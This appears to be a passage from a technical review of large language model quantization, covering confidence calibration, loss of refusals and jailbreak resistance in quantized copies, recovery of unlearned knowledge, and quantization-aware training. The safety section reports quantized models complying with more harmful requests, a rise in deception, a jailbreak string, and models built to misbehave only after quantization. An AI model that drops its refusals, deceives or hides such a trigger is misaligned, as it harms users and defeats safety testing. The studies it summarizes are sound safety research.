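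Quantization probably did not cause the change in the M-ratio ranking. Science comes first here, but it came last, with an M-ratio of 0.788, in Cacioli's earlier study, which tested the same model in the same 5-bit format on different questions. If changing the questions can reorder the subjects within one format, the reordering between formats may also be noise. The model also chose its words with some randomness, so even two runs of the same file would have differed.

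The stable AUROC ranking is encouraging but weak evidence. With four subjects, two unrelated rankings would match by chance once in 24 times. At 16 bits, the top three subjects are only 0.012 apart, less than the standard error of about 0.02 for a single subject. Cacioli also made this comparison only after a planned training experiment had failed. Because the comparison covers one 8B model in one fairly mild format, it can show that the ranking can hold after quantization, but not that it would hold in other models or at 4 bits.

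### Computed and stated confidence

All the results so far use confidence that researchers computed from a model's probabilities. Users of a chat service often can't see those probabilities and may instead ask the model how sure it is. The reply is generated text and may not match the probabilities. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), which measures stated confidence in models that read images, cites earlier research in which most stated scores fell between 80 and 100.

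Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, tested both computed and stated confidence in 4-bit GPTQ and bitsandbytes copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using two sets of science and common-sense questions. For computed confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For stated confidence, they showed the model its answer and some alternatives and asked it for a score.

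Error rose after quantization in 41 of 48 measurements (21 of 24 for computed confidence and 20 of 24 for stated confidence). The size of the change varied widely. For Llama's stated confidence, GPTQ raised one error measure by 48% and 24% on the two sets of questions, while bitsandbytes raised it by only 3% and 2%. None of Mistral's errors changed by more than 3%.

The 48 measurements come from 24 comparisons, each scored in two ways, and neither score measures calibration alone. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21. Some of the increases may therefore reflect lower accuracy, or confidence that separates right from wrong answers less well.

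### What recalibration can repair

Zhong and colleagues recalibrated the confidence of quantized models by training a soft prompt, a set of 256 artificial tokens placed before each question, while leaving the quantized weights unchanged. This lowered the calibration error in 38 of 48 measurements, but on one of the two error measures, the error in Qwen's computed confidence rose by 40–53%. The soft prompt also improved accuracy, in one case from 55.5% to 71.7%, and its training questions came from the same two collections as the test questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on the task rather than from reversing the effects of quantization.

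A simpler method is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out a model's probabilities are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them all to add up to 1. Values below 1 ("cooling") favour the most probable token, and values above 1 ("warming") even out the probabilities. The table applies this method to two imaginary quantized copies.

| | red | blue | green |
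|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Copy A | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Copy A, cooled (T = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Copy B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Copy B, cooled (T = 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Copy B, warmed (T = 2) | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Copy A ranks the words in the right order but spreads probability too evenly, and lowering the temperature corrects this completely. Copy B swaps the ranks of "red" and "blue". Lowering its temperature increases its KL divergence from the original from 0.63 to 1.44 nats. Raising the temperature instead reduces the divergence to 0.38 nats by giving some probability back to "red", but "blue" remains the most likely word at any temperature.

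*TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) found that the probabilities of a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B were too spread out on average. At a temperature of 0.6, they were as spread out as the original's at 0.74. Lowering the temperature brought the copy closer to the original on most tokens, where its top choice was unchanged, but the few tokens with a changed top choice needed a higher temperature. Those few tokens accounted for most of the total divergence, so the single temperature that best matched the original was 1.01, higher than the requested 0.6.

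The new setting, which also turned off a filter on improbable tokens, raised the copy's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 29.9% to 52.4%. The original scored 95.8%, so most of the loss remained. Temperature can't change which option a model ranks first, but in a long answer with randomly chosen tokens, it can change the text that follows. Here the new setting mainly stopped the copy from repeating itself until it ran out of space. When the requested temperature was already 1.0, the copy scored 50.4% without the correction and 49.0% with it.

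The right correction also depends on the model and the format. Athmaram and colleagues describe a study of reasoning models in NVFP4, which found that quantization made the models' probabilities too concentrated at uncertain steps. They saw the opposite in their own 3-bit copy.

*TempQuant* fits the temperature to the original's probabilities, while ordinary recalibration fits it to the correct answers. These aims can conflict. For example, if the original was overconfident, a copy can't both match its confidence and be well calibrated. When Yang, Hou and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each model and set of questions, ECE improved, but every flipped answer stayed flipped. In another test, an adaptive temperature moved the copies' probabilities further from the originals'. More flexible corrections raised accuracy from 68.3% to as much as 70.3%, but agreement with the originals'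 answers fell from 82.5% to about 78%.

GPTQ uses its calibration set during quantization, so choosing a different set can keep more of the original model's decisions from changing. Yang, Hou and colleagues tested this by having models judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Quantized copies agreed with their originals 74.5% of the time when the calibration set was Wikipedia text, and 85.0% when it was mostly questions on which the original was unsure. But the second set did worse than several others on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so a developer would have to know in advance which decisions matter most.

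### Confidence in quantized reasoning models

Tests on quantized reasoning models have used the probabilities the models compute. Lotfi and colleagues compared token probabilities in the R1 distillations, and Athmaram and colleagues later ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on. Both studies compared the quantized models with their originals, but this comparison doesn't show whether high confidence goes with correct final answers.

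*BitCal-TTS* (2026) computes a confidence score while a quantized model reasons, based partly on how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It multiplies the score by 0.85 for models of 4 bits or fewer, so the system is slower to treat an answer as certain. The factor is the same for all of these models, although the effect of 4-bit quantization on confidence differed widely between models in the other studies.

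None of these studies tested the confidence that a quantized reasoning model states in words. Zhong and colleagues measured stated confidence in models that answer without long reasoning, so their results may not carry over to reasoning models. A reasoning model can use its reasoning to judge its answer, so a quantized copy that reasons differently might state a different confidence even when it reaches the same answer.

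## Refusals and jailbreak resistance after quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, usually after the models have learned most of what they know. Tests of knowledge and reasoning don't measure these refusals, so a quantized copy could match the original's benchmark scores and still answer requests the original would refuse.

### What safety tests measure

Studies of safety after quantization report at least four different things, and a copy can improve on one while getting worse on another.

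- Refusal of plainly harmful requests, which ask for something dangerous in ordinary words.
- Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.
- Refusal of harmless requests (over-refusal), such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.
- Coherence. A reply that repeats itself or makes no sense neither refuses nor helps.

Incoherent replies can make a damaged model look safer than it is. The table shows invented results for 100 harmful requests.

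| Reply | Original | Quantized copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 80 | 42 |
| Helps | 20 | 18 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 40 |

A grader that looks for harmful content finds it in 20% of the original's replies and 18% of the copy's. The copy's rate is lower because 40 of its 100 replies are incoherent. It helped in 18 of the 60 coherent ones, or 30%. A grader that searches for refusal phrases and counts everything else as compliance would report 20% for the original and 58% for the copy, because it would count the incoherent replies as compliance.

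Something similar may have happened in *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which added random noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between the second-strongest and the strongest noise, perplexity rose from 15.9 to 22.3. The share of replies classified as harmful fell from 25.7% to 23.3% with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but rose from 37.3% to 62.7% with Meta's Llama Guard.

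A grader can also count nonsense as compliance. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 450 unsafe or inappropriate requests from SORRY-Bench. In the INT4 copy, 42% of the replies failed a check for repeated phrases, up from 3% in BF16. A judge model counted 78% of the INT4 replies as complying, up from 57% in BF16. The two INT4 shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the replies were both repetitive and counted as compliance.

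Graders can misjudge even coherent replies. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) tested a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. This version points out that a request is illegal, then offers a safe alternative. A search for refusal phrases found no refusals, and a grader model rated 34.5% of its replies harmful, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. The researchers think the grader misread the longer answers.

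### Harmful replies before and after quantization

Early work found that compression could make models more or less safe. According to Prosvirnin and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 24 settings on four benchmarks. They wrote one of the benchmarks, a set of 1,067 safety questions, because older sets had become too easy for current models. They also had people check the automatic judgements. The effect of a quantization method depended on the model.

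Liu, Wu and colleagues found a clear loss of safety in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after quantization. The table shows how often the model gave harmful replies to HarmBench requests, according to three graders, and its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks.

| Version | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | Refusal-phrase search | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 67.8% |
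| W4A16 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 65.3% |
| W4A4 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% | 56.0% |

Quantizing the weights to 4 bits (W4A16) raised the harmful rate by about 10 points, roughly doubling it, under all three graders. The W4A16 copy also lost 2.5 points on ordinary tasks, more than the best 4-bit copies of similar models lose, so more careful quantization might have preserved more refusals. The W4A4 copy was much worse at everything, and its scores differ by up to 16 points between graders, so it is weak evidence of how a usable copy would behave.

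*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. Kadadekar tested six models of up to about 7 billion weights, comparing AWQ and GPTQ copies with GGUF files at several levels of precision. He flagged a copy if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its text quality, measured by BERTScore, fell by no more than 2. BERTScore uses a neural network to compare a model's text with a reference answer.

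| Format | Copies | Flagged | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, about 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, "4-bit" (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, "3-bit" (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, "2-bit" (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column uses a judge model's labels. The flags apparently rely on a search for refusal phrases, so one 3-bit copy could exceed the 10-point threshold even though the judge model's labels showed a smaller change. By the phrase search, the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points.

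These results are good evidence that BERTScore can't replace a safety test, but they don't show that the damaged copies were otherwise as good as their originals. The BERTScore of that GPTQ copy rose by 8.5 points. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so BERTScore was probably a poor measure of quality here.

The gap between formats is also surprising. The "4-bit" GGUF files store somewhat more bits per weight than the AWQ and GPTQ copies, but even the 2-bit files lost far fewer refusals than the worst AWQ and GPTQ copies. Blaming the quantization methods would require confirming that every copy ran with the same chat template, since changing the template alone can flip many answers.

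### Why results differ in direction

Two of the studies tested the same small Qwen3 models and got different results. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version complied with.

| Model | Study | Requests | BF16 | INT8 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agnihotri and colleagues | SORRY-Bench | 56.7% | 59.8% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prosvirnin and colleagues | StrongREJECT | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
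| Qwen3-4B | Agnihotri and colleagues | SORRY-Bench | 14.7% | 13.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prosvirnin and colleagues | StrongREJECT | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

One reason is the quality of the 4-bit copies. Prosvirnin and colleagues used NF4 from bitsandbytes, while Agnihotri and colleagues appear to have used plain rounding in groups of 128 weights. Their INT4 copy of the 1.7B model fell from 41.5% to 9.2% on the coding test HumanEval, so quantization had badly damaged its general ability as well as its safety. Their AWQ copy of the 4B model complied with fewer SORRY-Bench requests than the original did (11.0%).

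The requests also differ in severity. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests that a model should clearly refuse, whereas SORRY-Bench includes milder ones, such as a request for an insult. A model is probably less certain whether to refuse mild requests, and rounding mostly changes decisions that were already close. Consistent with this, Agnihotri and colleagues found a larger effect on DeceptionBench, whose requests for deception are often morally ambiguous. The 4B model's rate of deception rose from 42.7% to 53.7% when it was quantized to INT4.

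The choice of grader can change the measured compliance rate more than quantization does. With SORRY-Bench's own grader, Qwen3-4B complied with 35.9% of a similar set of requests in BF16 and 44.1% in INT4, more than twice the rates in the table. The table's increase from 14.7% to 19.0% may also be partly due to chance, since it comes from 13 more replies out of 300, about 1.4 standard errors. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each test once and calculated no confidence intervals.

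Refusals of harmless requests have received less attention. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested models on 320 harmless requests that contain alarming words. Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 14.7% of them in BF16 and 15.0% in NF4, and the three ordinary Qwen3 models refused 3–4% in BF16 and 2–4% in NF4. The quantized copies therefore did not keep their rates of harmful replies low by refusing everything.

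There is also little evidence on jailbreaks. Agnihotri and colleagues found that adding a particular string of text to requests widened the compliance gap between the BF16 and INT4 versions of Qwen3-4B from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points. More than half of the change came from the BF16 model complying less often, while the INT4 model's compliance rose only from 44.1% to 46.2%. A phrase search counted 80% of the INT4 model's replies as compliant, but many of those merely opened with agreement. The experiment shows that an attack can affect the two versions differently, but not that quantized models are generally much easier to jailbreak.

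### Why ordinary text may not protect refusals

Methods such as GPTQ try to keep a layer's output close to the original on the calibration set, which is usually ordinary text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this goal gives a method no reason to protect refusals. If a share r of the calibration text involves refusals, then

average error = (1 − r) × error on ordinary text + r × error on refusals

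Suppose a quantization method rounds a layer in whichever of two ways gives the lower average error on its calibration set. Rounding A gives an error of 1.00 on ordinary text and 9 on refusals, and rounding B gives 1.01 and 2. If the set contains no refusals, the method chooses A, although B is much better on refusals and barely worse on ordinary text. If refusals made up just 1% of the set, the averages would be 1.08 for A and 1.02 for B, and the method would choose B.

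The noise experiments by Liu, Wu and colleagues provide some support for this. Adding mild random noise to the weights lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 2.9 points, slightly more than W4A16 did, but raised the harmful rate by only 3 to 4 points, compared with about 10 for W4A16. On this model, quantization damaged refusals more than random noise that had about the same effect on ordinary tasks.

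Kadadekar identified the neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and found that they had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. But the ratio was no higher in the quantized copies that had lost their refusals, so it can't explain why only some copies lost them. The direction in the activations that researchers associate with refusal also barely changed in any copy.

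Calibration text can't be the whole explanation, because some methods, such as NF4, use none. The NF4 copies in *Silent Alarm* kept their refusals. A method that isn't designed to protect refusals may still preserve them if its errors are small enough. The use of ordinary text for calibration mainly explains why nobody can rely on refusals surviving.

### Methods that protect or restore refusals

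Wee and colleagues changed the goal itself. Their method, CAQ, compares the quantized copy with two models, the finished chat model and the pretrained model from which the developer made it. It adjusts the numbers before rounding to minimize

loss = KL(chat model, copy) − 0.75 × KL(pretrained model, copy)

The first term keeps the copy close to the chat model on its 500 most probable tokens. The second rewards distance from the pretrained model, but only on the 500 tokens where the chat and pretrained models differ most, because safety training probably affected those. The calibration set is still 128 samples of Wikipedia text.

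The table shows scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. CAQ builds on OSTQuant, and both quantized copies are W4A4.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Chat model, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| CAQ | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

CAQ recovered about half of OSTQuant's loss in Llama-3.1-8B but only a tenth in Qwen2-7B. The Llama-3.1 result may be somewhat inflated, because Wee and colleagues compared settings on that model and the scores varied (58.1 with a factor of 0.5, 60.1 with 0.75 and 59.0 with 1). SafetyBench also tests whether a model knows what is safe rather than whether it refuses. Wee and colleagues do report that CAQ resisted AdvBench's harmful prompts better than the other methods, but only for Qwen2-7B.

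Another option is to restore safety after quantization, which Q-resafe (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does by training the quantized model. According to Wee and colleagues, this method requires specially chosen data and works only when the weights alone are quantized, with some kept at higher precision.

Liu, Wu and colleagues instead prepared the model before quantization. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of extra safety training, then briefly tested slightly altered versions of its weights and moved the weights towards the versions that stayed safe. They tried this second stage on all layers and on only the layers that seemed most sensitive. The table shows the average of the harmful rates from their three graders.

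| Training before quantization | 16-bit | W4A16 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.7% | 34.7% |
| Safety training | 6.6% | 10.3% | 23.8% |
| Safety training, then all layers | not reported | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Safety training, then sensitive layers | 6.8% | 8.8% | 19.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. With it, the W4A16 copy was about as safe as the original 16-bit model, although its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by another 2.6 points. Refining only the sensitive layers helped at W4A4, but the W4A16 copy did better when the researchers refined every layer.

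Quantization can even repair damage from elsewhere. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address models that became unsafe because someone fine-tuned them for a new task. For harmless prompts, their method keeps the activations close to those of the fine-tuned model. For harmful prompts, it pushes them towards the side of a dividing line where the original, safer model had placed such prompts:

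loss = change on harmless prompts + λ × penalty for harmful prompts on the wrong side

Here λ sets the balance between the two goals. After fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 44.2% on AdvBench. An 8-bit copy made with Q-realign scored 8.7%, and its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. Gemma-2-9B's harmful score fell from 67.1% to 4.0%. MMLU does not measure whether the copies also started to refuse harmless requests. Tan and colleagues did not set out to match the fine-tuned model, so these results show that quantization can be designed to lower harmful scores, but not how ordinary quantization affects them.

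### Knowledge that training had removed

Unlearning means training a model to forget particular material, such as private data. Wee and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that quantization can bring back up to 83% of the forgotten information. The figure applies to models that had gone through unlearning, so it doesn't mean that a 4-bit copy of an ordinary chat model will reveal 83% of what the original refuses to discuss.

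This is likely because unlearning changes many weights only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.3, so the quantized copy has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. 8-bit quantization rounds in much smaller steps and would preserve more of these changes.

The same process could partly reverse an edit that removes refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to stop it refusing. They used AUROC to measure how well its internal activity distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones. NF4 quantization raised this from 0.59, close to chance, to 0.68, which suggests that rounding undid part of the edit. But the share of harmful replies fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, and the quantized model still refused nothing.

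### Whether safety tests on the original carry over

Tests on the original model are a reasonable guide to how a well-made 8-bit copy will behave. INT8 changed the harmful rate by less than 2 points in the ordinary models that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested, and refusals changed by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's 8-bit files. Agnihotri and colleagues found somewhat larger increases with INT8, 3.1 points on SORRY-Bench for the 1.7B model and 4.3 points on DeceptionBench for the 4B model, but these could be noise.

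Safety tests on an original model are not enough to show that a 4-bit copy is safe. Some 4-bit copies refused harmful requests as reliably as their originals, while others gave twice as many harmful replies. A user can't tell which kind they have from the number of bits or a good score on ordinary tasks. A developer can test its own copies, but anyone can quantize a model with public weights, and those copies may behave differently. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well only until it is quantized.

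Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Larger models usually lose less on benchmarks when quantized, and the same may be true of refusals, but these studies did not test it.

Safety tests also need many prompts, because harmful replies from a good model are rare. Gemma-2-9B gave 7 harmful replies to 313 requests in BF16, 1 in INT8 and 7 in NF4. Seven out of 313 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 4.5%, so one version's true rate could be double another's even if both gave 7 harmful replies.

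## Training models to work at low precision

Most of the losses described so far came from quantizing a finished model without training it further. A developer with the resources for more training can let the weights adapt to the rounding. Quantization-aware training (QAT) does this by training the rounded model on an ordinary task, such as predicting text. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) trains it to imitate the original, unquantized model.

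### Rounding during training

QAT keeps a precise copy of every weight, usually in BF16, and computes a rounded copy from it at each step. Suppose the precise weight is 0.34 and the low-precision format allows only multiples of 0.1. A training step then has four parts:

1. The software rounds the weight to 0.3.
2. The model processes some text with the rounded weights, and the software computes the loss.
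3. The software calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each rounded weight would change the loss.
4. It uses that gradient to adjust the precise weight, 0.34.

A weight of 0.34 still rounds to 0.3 after a slight change, so the true gradient for the precise weight is zero, which would leave it unchanged during training. To avoid this, the software passes the gradient through as though no rounding had occurred, a trick called the straight-through estimator. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200*, a blog post on an open-source version of the method, calls the rounding "fake quantization" because the software still stores and multiplies the rounded values as 16-bit numbers.

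The precise copy lets small adjustments add up. If the weight starts at 0.34 and each step adds 0.004, it reaches 0.352 after three steps, and its rounded value changes from 0.3 to 0.4. Without the precise copy, the weight would go from 0.3 to 0.304 and round back to 0.3 every time. When training ends, the developer rounds the weights once more and stores them in the smaller format.

### Learning from the text or from the baseline

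For a model that predicts text, the two methods minimize different losses at each position:

QAT loss = −ln q(the token that comes next in the training text)

QAD loss = KL(baseline, quantized model)

Suppose the baseline model gives "blue" a probability of 0.20, the quantized model gives it 0.30, and the next word in the text is "blue". Quantization-aware training (QAT) raises the quantized model's probability above 0.30, further from the baseline, while quantization-aware distillation (QAD) lowers it towards 0.20.

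Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at Nvidia compared the two methods in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026). They trained NVFP4 copies of the 49-billion-weight Llama Nemotron Super V1 on text from the model's fine-tuning data, then tested them on 5,000 unseen samples from the same data.

| Version | Prediction loss | KL divergence from BF16 |
|---|---|---|
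| BF16 | 0.408 | 0 |
| QAT | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| QAD | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The QAT copy matched the baseline's prediction loss, while the QAD copy's loss was slightly worse. But the QAT copy's probabilities had moved much further from the baseline's than the QAD copy's had, so it had become a different model despite the matching loss.

QAD is also easier to apply to a model that was trained in several stages. After pretraining, a current model may go through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), several rounds of reinforcement learning, and merging, which combines the weights of several trained versions. To reproduce this with QAT, a developer would have to repeat every stage with the rounding switched on. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the data. QAD needs only the finished model and some text to run through both the original and the quantized version.

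### Nvidia's results with QAD

Xin and colleagues tested QAD on several of Nvidia's own models. The table compares QAD with PTQ and QAT, all in NVFP4. SciCode tests scientific programming. The last column shows the difference, in points, between the QAD copy and the baseline.

| Model | Test | BF16 | PTQ | QAT | QAD | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49B) | MATH-500 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 94.6 | −1.2 |
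| | AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 | −0.4 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 | −2.0 |
| | IFEval | 87.5 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 87.8 | +0.3 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9B) | MATH-500 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 | −0.6 |
| | AIME 2025 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 | +0.4 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 62.7 | −1.3 |
| | IFEval | 90.3 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 89.3 | −1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | GPQA-Diamond | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 | −0.3 |
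| | SciCode | 33.0 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 32.3 | −0.7 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7B) | AIME 2024 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 | −1.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 | −1.5 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 | −1.0 |

Three more tests of Nemotron 3 Nano bring the total to 16 comparisons. On average, PTQ lowered scores by 3.6 points and QAD by 1.0. The QAD copies still scored below the baseline in 14 of the 16, so a small loss probably remains. The largest loss with QAD was 3.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where Nemotron 3 Nano scored 72.1 in BF16 and 68.9 with both PTQ and QAD.

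The true gap may be somewhat larger. In each experiment, the researchers took the ten saved versions with the lowest validation loss and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. If ten equally good versions had averages that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest average would be about 0.8 points too high.

QAT did worse than PTQ on Nemotron 3 Nano and AceReason, the two models that had learned mainly through reinforcement learning. QAT trained them partly or wholly on example answers from before the reinforcement learning, and Xin and colleagues think this pulled the models back towards those examples. This is evidence against using QAT as a short repair at the end, but not against using it throughout post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). On an image-reading model with a single fine-tuning stage, QAT and QAD gave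 similar results.

Extra training doesn't always beat careful rounding. Egiazarian and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in NVFP4 and found that QAT recovered 95.4% of the original's average score on four benchmarks, compared with 95.7% for GPTQ and 94.8% for plain rounding. QAD can lower scores if the learning rate is too high. At 100 times the best rate, Nemotron Nano V2 scored 65.2 on AIME 2025, below the 69.8 it scored with PTQ. Very large models may not need QAD. In Xin and colleagues' results, PTQ alone lowered no score by more than 1.2 points for either a 253B Nemotron model or DeepSeek-R1.

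Nvidia sells the processors that support NVFP4, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It has published the code and several of the quantized models, so others can check the results.

### Behaviour outside the training text

The text used in QAD covers only some of what a model can do. Xin and colleagues tested how much the choice of text matters by training copies of AceReason, a model that specializes in mathematics and programming, on several kinds of text.

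| Text used for QAD | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PTQ) | 69.4 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics and code | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics only | 71.0 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
| Code only | 71.0 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Baseline's answers to training prompts | 71.9 | 61.3 | 52.6 |
| Baseline's correct answers only | 70.5 | 61.6 | 52.3 |
| Baseline's text from a single start token | 70.1 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
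| Random tokens | 68.6 | 60.0 | 51.7 |

Training on code alone restored most of the lost accuracy in mathematics, so QAD can repair skills that its training text doesn't directly cover. The training text also didn't need to contain correct answers, because QAD trains a model to match the baseline, including its mistakes. Synthetic data is therefore a practical substitute when the original data is unavailable.

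However, mathematics and programming are closely related, and both kinds of text contain long step-by-step reasoning. Recovering ability in one by training on the other is therefore weak evidence that QAD would restore refusals or fluency in Swahili. When the training text was random tokens, the copy averaged 60.1 over the three tests, compared with 60.0 for PTQ. Learning to agree with the baseline on just any input is therefore not enough, and the text has to resemble what the model will be used for, at least loosely.

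Recovery can be uneven even within reasoning tasks. When Nemotron 3 Nano was trained only on answers its baseline had generated, it improved on four tests, but its AIME 2025 score was 82.7, compared with 85.0 after post-training quantization (PTQ). The test used 30 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the drop could be chance.

Xin and colleagues did not test refusals, confidence calibration or languages other than English. The KL divergence of 0.004 is not enough to show that the low-precision model matches the original in these areas, because they measured it on the same kind of text they had trained on. A developer could easily measure KL divergence on harmful requests or Swahili text. If it were high, the developer could add such prompts to the training text without writing any answers.

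### Kimi K2 Thinking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used QAT during post-training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of which are active for each token. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that quantization often causes substantial losses in reasoning models because they write very long outputs. The company applied QAT to the experts, with 4-bit integer weights, and reports that the model generates text about twice as fast as a result.

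Moonshot's concern is reasonable because the model could use up to 96,000 or 128,000 reasoning tokens per problem in some of the company's tests. But studies of quantized reasoning models found the largest losses in small models and at 3 bits, and DeepSeek-R1 lost little in NVFP4 with PTQ alone. Moonshot calls the speed-up "lossless" but gives all its scores in INT4, with no BF16 or PTQ version for comparison, so it is unclear how much QAT helped.

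The teams behind slime and SGLang, two open-source software projects, reproduced the method with several partners. In their reinforcement learning runs, an INT4 copy of the model generated the answers while the teams trained the higher-precision weights with simulated rounding. They trained Qwen3-235B and K2 Thinking this way on mathematics problems and tested both on AIME 2024 every ten steps.

LMSYS reports that the INT4 scores closely followed those from training and answering in BF16, and peaked at about the same level. It plots the curves but gives no table of scores. AIME 2024 is also such a small test that a difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The Qwen result is more informative, because K2 Thinking had already been through INT4 training at Moonshot, so even its BF16 run presumably started from weights rounded to 4 bits.

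The teams also measured the gap between the log-probabilities that the training software and the answering software gave to the same text. For Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, this gap was almost the same with INT4 as with BF16, and smaller than with FP8. This shows that the two halves of the INT4 system gave similar log-probabilities, but not that the resulting model matched one trained entirely in BF16.

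### Models without a 16-bit original

K2 Thinking is one of several prominent models whose developers have published only a low-precision version.

| Model | Low-precision format | Parts in 4 bits | Training with quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | MXFP4 weights | Expert layers | Post-training |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | INT4 weights | Expert layers | Post-training |
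| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | MXFP4 weights, MXFP8 activations | Expert layers | From supervised fine-tuning onward |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the expert layers hold over 90% of the weights in the gpt-oss models, and storing these weights in MXFP4 lets the larger model fit on a single 80 GB processor. The card doesn't describe the training procedure in more detail. OpenAI says on its *gpt-oss-120b* page that it ran all its evaluations in MXFP4.

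Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, came out in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) confirms the model's formats and that QAT began at the supervised fine-tuning stage. Users on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, soon asked for a BF16 version. One of them quoted Moonshot's technical report, which states that QAT also covered reinforcement learning and that everything outside the experts stayed in higher precision.

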